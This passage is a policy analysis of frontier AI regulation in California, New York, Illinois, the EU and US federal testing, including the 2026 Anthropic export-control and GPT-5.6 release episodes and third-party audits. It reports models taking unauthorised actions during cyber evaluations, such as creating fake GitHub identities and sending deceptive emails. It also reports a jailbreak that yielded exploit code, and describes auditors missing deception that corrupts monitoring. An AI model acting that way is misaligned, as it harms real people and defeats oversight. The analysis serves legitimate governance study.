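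If a framework is binding, the attorney general could sue a company for breaking a precise commitment, whereas a clause saying that the company "may" shut a system down creates almost no legal exposure. A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend the vague wording that SaferAI's researchers marked down. SB 53 limits this incentive only a little, by listing the subjects that a framework must address.

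SB 53 also lets a developer change its thresholds, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Google DeepMind, which removed numerical benchmarks in 2025 without a clear explanation, would now have to give one. Anthropic ended its automatic duty to pause in a February 2026 rewrite, after SB 53 had taken effect. The law did not prevent this, because nobody has to approve the developer's justification.

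### New York considered a ban on release

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that was stronger than the final law. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. But according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, the ban would have applied only if the developer itself judged the risk unreasonable.

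Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. Her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which replaced much of the text with language from California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the original coverage test combined 10^26 operations with computing costs above $100 million. The final version uses California's definition.

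The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not ban releasing models. It repeats California's clause on developer-defined thresholds almost word for word, but adds that a company's framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles them. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

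New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the act, and large developers share the cost. The office can write rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting and publication requirements. It could use these powers to demand clearer explanations of a company's thresholds, but the act does not expressly let it set thresholds itself.

### Illinois adds an auditor

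Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 1 January 2027, developers must file a disclosure statement, mainly about their ownership and contacts, and whistleblowers are protected. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

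Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it can restrict copying and note-taking. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving the report.

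Under the Illinois law, the auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor also has to check whether the company followed its own framework, because the law requires it to. The audit does not assess whether the framework is adequate, because Illinois copied California's clause on thresholds. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would make some of the judgments that Illinois leaves to the company.

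A competent compliance audit could still catch serious failures. An auditor who tested whether promised safeguards were working might have found much sooner that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were not running on contractors' conversations.

The payment rules remove the most blatant conflict of interest but still let the developer choose its auditor and replace a strict one the following year. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence, this arrangement scores 2 out of 3. The act also doesn't require the developer to disclose which other auditors it approached. Illinois could have assigned auditors itself and paid them from the fees it already charges large developers to cover the cost of administering the act.

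Rewind 93.5, a local news site, reported that amendments to the audit clause answered concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and a group called Secure AI. The changes clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of confidential information. Lawmakers also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028. Clearer qualifications may well make the audits better, and these amendments do not show that the industry weakened the bill. But the delay means no developer has to hire an auditor under the act for more than a year, while new frontier models arrive every few months.

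The three state laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as a de facto national standard. Federal agencies may challenge them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the firm's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

### The European presumption of risk

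The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly those that could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has the relevant "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and it was still in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

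A common rule of thumb gives an idea of the scale. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

This model would be well above the European threshold but below the American one.

A provider must notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk with evidence that the model's capabilities do not present one, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Europe's test for which models are covered is therefore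 more flexible than the American tests, which rest on fixed numbers.

The threshold of 10^25 operations may also come to cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or consider tests based on capabilities.

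### Risk tiers that the provider writes

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta has refused. The code's chapter on severe risks, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every signatory to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

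For each danger, the provider defines measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The provider then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

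Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons could serve as a tier that a model has not reached, but it is doubtful that a threshold without numbers counts as measurable, so the Code gives the AI Office grounds to ask for a firmer one. But the Code does not specify the right tier, and two providers could adopt quite different tiers for the same danger.

Signatories must also assess, at least once a year, whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they have adhered to them. The American laws do not require developers to judge adequacy. In Europe the provider, not an outside body, makes this assessment.

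Outsiders have a more definite role in testing. A signatory must have qualified, independent evaluators test the model for each severe risk, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model whose risks the provider found acceptable. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and must not create a materially different danger. A company's most capable new model would seldom qualify, which is sensible. However, if the earlier model was on the market before the Code appeared, it need not have been evaluated by outsiders.

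The other exception applies when a provider can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of a sufficient search is an early public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days. The provider can then proceed without outside tests, but it must allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations can test frontier models for biological or cyber risks. It also gives a company that doesn't want outside testing a reason to make the work unattractive to evaluators, though the company would have to justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office.

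The provider chooses the evaluators and explains its choice. It must give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that 20 business days are enough for most tests. The provider includes the results in a report, which it sends to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, most of the report can arrive up to 15 business days later. The provider therefore doesn't need to wait for approval, and millions of people may already be using the model while the Office is still reading the report.

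### What the AI Office can do now

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and the EU's delay of other parts of the AI Act did not affect them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict a model's availability or have the provider withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, which could plausibly affect a release decision.

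The Office plans to begin with technical compliance dialogues, in which officials question providers about their methods, rather than with fines. The European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice". It has held them since 2025 and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that if a provider offers commitments during a formal dialogue over a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. This could include a developer's own threshold, which the company could then no longer change at will.

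Christoph doubts that the Office has the staff to use its powers fully. The experts who led the drafting wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had recruited leading specialists by paying more and hiring faster. The Office now has a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That should help, but outside advisers cannot replace a permanent team that reads every report and repeats the important tests.

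The table compares the four regimes. Its third column concerns the capability level at which a developer must act, not the legal definition of a catastrophe.

| Law | Who sets the coverage threshold | Who sets the danger threshold | Who tests | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Legislature: 10^26 operations; $500m revenue for most duties | Developer | Developer; outside testers optional | Attorney general, if a breach comes to light | $1m per violation |
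| New York RAISE Act | Legislature: same numbers | Developer | Developer; outside testers optional | New state office and attorney general | $1m, then $3m per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature: same numbers | Developer | Developer; outside testers optional | Yearly auditor chosen by the developer; attorney general | $1m, then $3m per violation |
| EU AI Act with Code | EU legislators: presumption at 10^25 operations, which the Commission can amend | Provider; AI Office can object | Provider and outside evaluators, with two exceptions | AI Office, which can run its own tests | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

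In the three American states, no official has to agree that a model is safe enough, and federal testing before release is voluntary. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office can reject a provider's reasoning and act on its own view of the risk. The Office normally uses this power after a provider has chosen its tiers and applied them, so it has to find the resources and evidence to challenge a decision already made.

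### Confidence in developers, or the lack of an alternative

One explanation for this pattern is that lawmakers respect developers' judgment. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to "leverage industry expertise", and noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. The European Commission states in its *General FAQ* that providers who follow the Code "benefit from increased trust", and that it will focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to it. Companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information.

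But the Commission says it trusts signatories more because they are transparent about what they are doing, which does not imply that their thresholds are right. California's legislators also qualified their praise, adding that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he warned against letting "a handful of actors" escape accountability, according to the Daily Herald. Legislators also banned false statements and protected employees who expose them, which suggests they were not content to take companies at their word.

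The other explanation is that lawmakers had no danger threshold to write into law. An official can calculate training computation, but there is no equally simple measure of how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes the computation threshold as "initial" and calls for capability benchmarks to supplement it. In California, a state-commissioned expert report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, and Senator Scott Wiener then amended SB 53 to follow it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

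Politics also played a part. Californian legislators learned from Newsom's veto how far they could go, and Hochul obtained a weaker bill than the one New York's legislature had passed. The legislature's version would have banned dangerous releases, but it relied on the developer to find that a release was dangerous and did not say how anyone else would identify one. This suggests that its drafters lacked a usable standard, since they were willing to ban such releases and could have put a stricter standard in the same bill.

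The laws show dependence on developers more than confidence in them. California's legislators came close to saying this in SB 53, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". New York's legislators repeated the sentence.

It is less certain that disclosure is a first step towards thresholds set by governments. The benchmarks that EU legislators asked for would help decide which models the law covers, not which are too dangerous to release. California's legislature foresaw "additional legislation" for smaller companies and less advanced models. New York's and Illinois's agencies will publish yearly reports that can recommend changes to the law, but they have not been told to develop a capability threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, and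 make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027.

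## When governments test models and decide on release

Although no American law requires federal approval for a frontier model, in June 2026 the federal government kept the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI away from most of their customers for two to three weeks. It published no threshold in either case. The two episodes are a useful test of government as an outside judge because officials restricted access to the models instead of only giving advice.

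### Two testing institutes

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a research unit that reports to the director of NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. When the Trump administration renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations." The department said CAISI would look for vulnerabilities and threats in AI systems, but also "enhance" American innovation and be the industry's main contact in government. These aims can conflict when a test result would delay a launch, although CAISI loses no revenue from the delay.

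CAISI tests companies' models by agreement. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary arrangements under President Biden. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* says the tests cover cybersecurity, misuse and broader national-security concerns, and that officials were not blocking releases. Developers can learn from this list what CAISI will examine, but not which results would be unacceptable.

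CAISI has published some of its work, including a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In June 2026, after reports that the administration had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials urging them to allow publication where possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the reported ban and the removal of documents about the testing agreements. Khanna (2026) also cited reports that the White House had ousted two of CAISI's leaders. One was Chris Fall, who left in July after three months as director. The department described his departure as a resignation, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* describes it as the second leadership change in three months.

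Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models with developers' cooperation, but it cannot block a release. In July 2026 it ran cybersecurity evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, giving the models internet access and turning off key safeguards. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. These included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, and that it was building tighter network controls.

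Outside testing can evidently cause harm itself. But the institute disclosed what happened even though it had set up the test environment and the disclosure was embarrassing for it as well as for the developers. That is some reason to believe its other reports.

### The June order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency then determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director must consult several officials before doing so, but does not have to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. The department does have a consulting role in the wider work.

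A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help select "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to the trusted partners, which could come well before the public release, though news reports usually describe the period as 30 days before public release.

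The NSA's threshold is an external standard based on capability, which none of the laws in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union contains. However, it covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Crossing it leads only to an invitation to share the model, whereas reaching OpenAI's own Critical level triggers a halt in development. The order does not specify what should happen if government testers find the model too dangerous.

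The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, ten days later.

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that an earlier outline gave the government 90 days with each model. If these accounts are right, the industry helped weaken the review before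 it began.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, but the White House did not publish the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying that the government did not have to "broadcast" everything unclassified. Nolan reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national-security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had been clearly defined.

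Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption would cover the Chinese models that Nolan says worry Washington most. Some smaller American developers fear instead that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Most of these developers have not seen the rules, so they cannot easily tell which fear is justified. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed its gaps in *The Many Open Questions*.

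### Anthropic and the export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent it a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

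According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not specify the security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said they had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in law.

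According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon used the jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. But this conclusion depends on comparing Fable 5 with existing tools, and officials have not disclosed what baseline they used.

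The government's account is much less detailed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. DW links officials' concerns to models that can find software flaws which foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he did not say what the model had to do to be approved.

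There is still a reasonable case for the order. Anthropic had said that an earlier Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly, and it relied on safeguards to make Fable 5 acceptable. A way around those safeguards was therefore serious, and officials may not have known at first how narrow it was. OpenAI later paused work on Astra under similar uncertainty, though it could cite a published definition that Astra might have met. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus argued that Anthropic had itself supplied the legal justification by describing its product as a weapon.

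Others suspected a political motive. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" in March, and Anthropic challenged that decision in court. Kahn quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who said he couldn't tell whether the export order was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme caution about national security. Most respondents to Verasight's June survey would not choose between Anthropic and the government, which is unsurprising if someone with Ball's experience could not tell what motivated the order.

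Anthropic ended the dispute by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear why the controls had to last 18 days. CAISI may have had reservations that Anthropic left out, since the public has only the company's summary, or other officials may have given CAISI's opinion little weight.

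Testing before release had not prevented the dispute either. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's institute and private groups helped attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch. Government testers may have missed the technique, or seen something like it and considered it minor. Either way, Anthropic and the government had no agreed rule for how serious a jailbreak must be before a model comes off the market. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how hard they are to find. It is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, so developers would largely be writing a standard that officials might use to judge them.

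While the models were still offline, Gillian Hadfield wrote in the Washington Examiner that there was "no neutral way to settle" the disagreement. Her article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), promotes the licensed private verifiers she helped devise, but her point does not depend on that remedy. One party had a product to sell, the other had a history of conflict with the seller, and nobody else had both the evidence and the authority to decide.

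### GPT-5.6 and the claim of unspecified criteria

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI began the launch with about 20 partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

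OpenAI had determined that Sol, the strongest version, was below its own Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that, in tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The government was therefore more cautious than the company's framework required. It may have been right, since the Critical level is extreme and a model can be dangerous well below it. But officials did not publish the threshold they used or their test results, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay was justified.

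CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff who stayed in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios on 7 July that the government had given a green light, and OpenAI announced that night that it would release the model widely on 9 July. A White House official disputed that description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI had also called its cooperation voluntary. But the request came while Anthropic's most advanced models were still under export controls, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

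| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| How it acted | Export-control order | Request |
| Immediate effect | Nobody could use either model | About 20 partners had access |
| Developer's own judgment | Safeguards strong; jailbreak minor | Below its Critical cyber threshold |
| Threshold published by the government | None | None |
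| Wide release | Fable 5 on 1 July | 9 July |

Officials also restricted OpenAI, with which they had no comparable quarrel, so a simple vendetta against Anthropic is less likely. They may still have treated the two companies unequally. OpenAI could plan around a request before its launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

In August the Washington nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". There is good evidence that the criteria were unspecified, since Anthropic received no specific explanation in its letter and the NSA's threshold is classified. But the public record does not show that the government was regularly preventing releases. The government restricted Fable 5 after its release,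 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in a limited form, and both models were widely available by the time ARI wrote. Two episodes in one month also do not establish that such interventions were regular, although companies might have reason to keep quiet about other requests.

ARI's complaint about missing criteria supports its own proposal for federal minimum standards for safety frameworks, but people with quite different views say much the same. Ball described an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears excessive regulation, called the new arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Their agreement makes the complaint more persuasive.

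The two episodes also show how much the government's testers depend on the companies they examine. In addition to the help from OpenAI's experts in Washington, Anthropic has promised staff to work alongside government evaluators and significant computing power for their tests. This help may make the tests better and faster, but it also lets a developer influence what testers learn about its model, which is the route to regulatory capture that Hadfield and Clark warned about. CAISI, which keeps losing its director, would be less exposed to this risk if it were stable and well funded.

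### What has to stay secret

Officials have good reasons to keep some test details secret. Publishing a serious hacking test could expose software flaws that nobody has repaired, or reveal which attacks the NSA finds difficult. Developers could also train their models on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, and a high score would then mean little. A company that knew the exact threshold might try to make its model score just below it.

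These reasons apply best to the test questions, less well to the threshold, and hardly at all to the procedure. The Next Web reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but not public. The government could keep the test questions secret and still describe its threshold in words, as OpenAI does for its Critical level. It could also name the models it has examined, report whether each crossed the threshold, and explain how a company can contest the result. Members of Congress or outside experts with security clearances could check whether the NSA treats all companies alike.

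Representative Lori Trahan would go further and move oversight to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan quotes her. That agency would still have to keep some cyber tests secret, and CAISI's trouble with publishing shows that civilian agencies are not always open. For now, outsiders know less about the NSA's threshold than about Anthropic's CB-2. Anthropic's definition may be vague, but the company publishes it, along with the scores and expert ratings behind each verdict.

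## Outside evaluations and audits in practice

Private organisations also evaluate frontier models, usually with the developer's permission, and they publish much more about their work than the NSA does. Some run their own tests, others check a developer's written argument that a model is safe, and since autumn 2026 a few have worked inside the companies. How much credibility they can add to a threshold the company set itself depends on what the company lets them see and publish, and on whether they judge the threshold itself or only whether the company followed it.

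Developers accept outside reviews in principle. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says third-party assessments can build confidence in safety claims, make the methods more independent and add expertise. But it recommends them only "where appropriate", and the developer usually decides when an assessment is appropriate.

### From contract to publication

An evaluator and a developer first agree on the question to study, the evaluator's access, the timetable and the rules for publishing. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they negotiate these contracts case by case and keep most of the terms confidential. Outsiders therefore seldom know whether the company refused a request to examine something else. A new group, the AI Evaluator Forum, has written a first standard for the field, AEF-1. Under AEF-1, payment should not depend on the result, and evaluators should disclose their conflicts of interest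 and choose their own methods.

The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model. With black-box access, the evaluator can send the model prompts and read its answers, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings. White-box access shows all of them, including the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Evaluators who want to know the worst a model could do also need a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses a question might still be able to answer it. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access.

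An evaluator with deeper access has to protect the developer's secrets. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. But METR has had security problems. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, they tried and failed to reach internal data through part of its systems that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) disclosed both incidents and believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but a developer might still hesitate to trust it with an unreleased model.

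Testing usually includes private sets of tasks, attempts to bypass safeguards, and efforts to draw out the model's full ability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations prompted models as a chatbot user would, which reveals little about an agent that can work alone for hours.

In other cases the evaluator reviews the developer's argument, as METR did with Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests.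 The review is much more informative to an outsider than a simple endorsement, because it shows that METR accepted the conclusion but thought the report's case for it was inadequate.

The developer normally reads a draft before publication. The developer can correct factual errors and ask the evaluator to remove secrets, but can also press for more favorable wording. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends limiting the developer's comments to fixed points in the process and, where appropriate, including its objections in the final record. METR addresses the problem by publishing its original review beside the updated one.

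The public version of a report often leaves out some of the evidence. In its review of the automated research section, METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public information, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, for which it read the unredacted text and described the redactions in the public version.

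### Four levels of assurance

Two evaluators can do very different amounts of work and both report that they found no serious problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels to show readers how much confidence such a statement deserves. The paper's cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | A claim it could support | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
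| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; selected documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed models; any concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; safety records; interviews across the company | The company's tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
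| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; any record or employee; continuous monitoring | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion |

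The paper recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The third and fourth were not yet feasible when it appeared in January 2026. It counts a 2025 METR review among the first audits at the lowest level. METR based its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review.

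For large developers, the shortage of access and qualified staff is a much bigger obstacle than cost. Some of the paper's 48 contributors work for organisations that would do this kind of work, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from more demand for it. This is a reason for some caution about the recommendations, but it hardly affects the table's account of what an auditor can miss.

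A higher level means that the auditor is more certain of the finding, not that the company met a stricter standard. Even at the fourth level, an audit might show with near certainty only that the company followed a lenient rule.

The paper asks auditors to compare companies with regulations and industry best practice as well as with their own policies. But it concedes that nobody has yet written generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough for frontier AI. For now, auditors must rely largely on personal judgment to decide whether a threshold is too lenient.

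### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

An evaluation improves safety only if somebody acts on it. The largest attempt to trace whether anyone does is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings from 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

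The researchers classed 211 of the findings as adverse. Each concerned an identifiable model or developer and described a possible safety hazard of a kind that developers' own frameworks recognise. Of the 211, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each of these, they checked whether the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding.

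They found such a response to 25 of 179 findings (14%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) in some documented way, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% is the share of findings with no documented response, not the share that companies ignored. It includes any flaw that a company fixed without crediting the evaluator. A company may have good reasons not to publicize a fix, since a detailed account can show attackers where to look. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites tests by the British and American government institutes that led developers to fix problems before release, and notes that system cards sometimes do not name the outside testers. Some developers may also prepare more carefully because they expect a review, which a search for responses to published findings would not detect.

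Other biases could make the evaluations look more effective than they are. A company may credit an outsider for a fix it had already planned. Developers can also influence whether an evaluation is published, so the findings they most dislike may be missing from the 449 reports. On balance, the true response rate is probably well above 14%, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. The study is therefore better evidence that the public cannot check what companies do than that companies do nothing. Casper also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and both works favour stronger formal oversight.

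In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what evaluators find. The dispute over Fable 5 supports her point. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor but trained a new classifier within weeks because export controls were keeping its models off the market, and most evaluators can't apply comparable pressure.

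### Evaluators inside the companies

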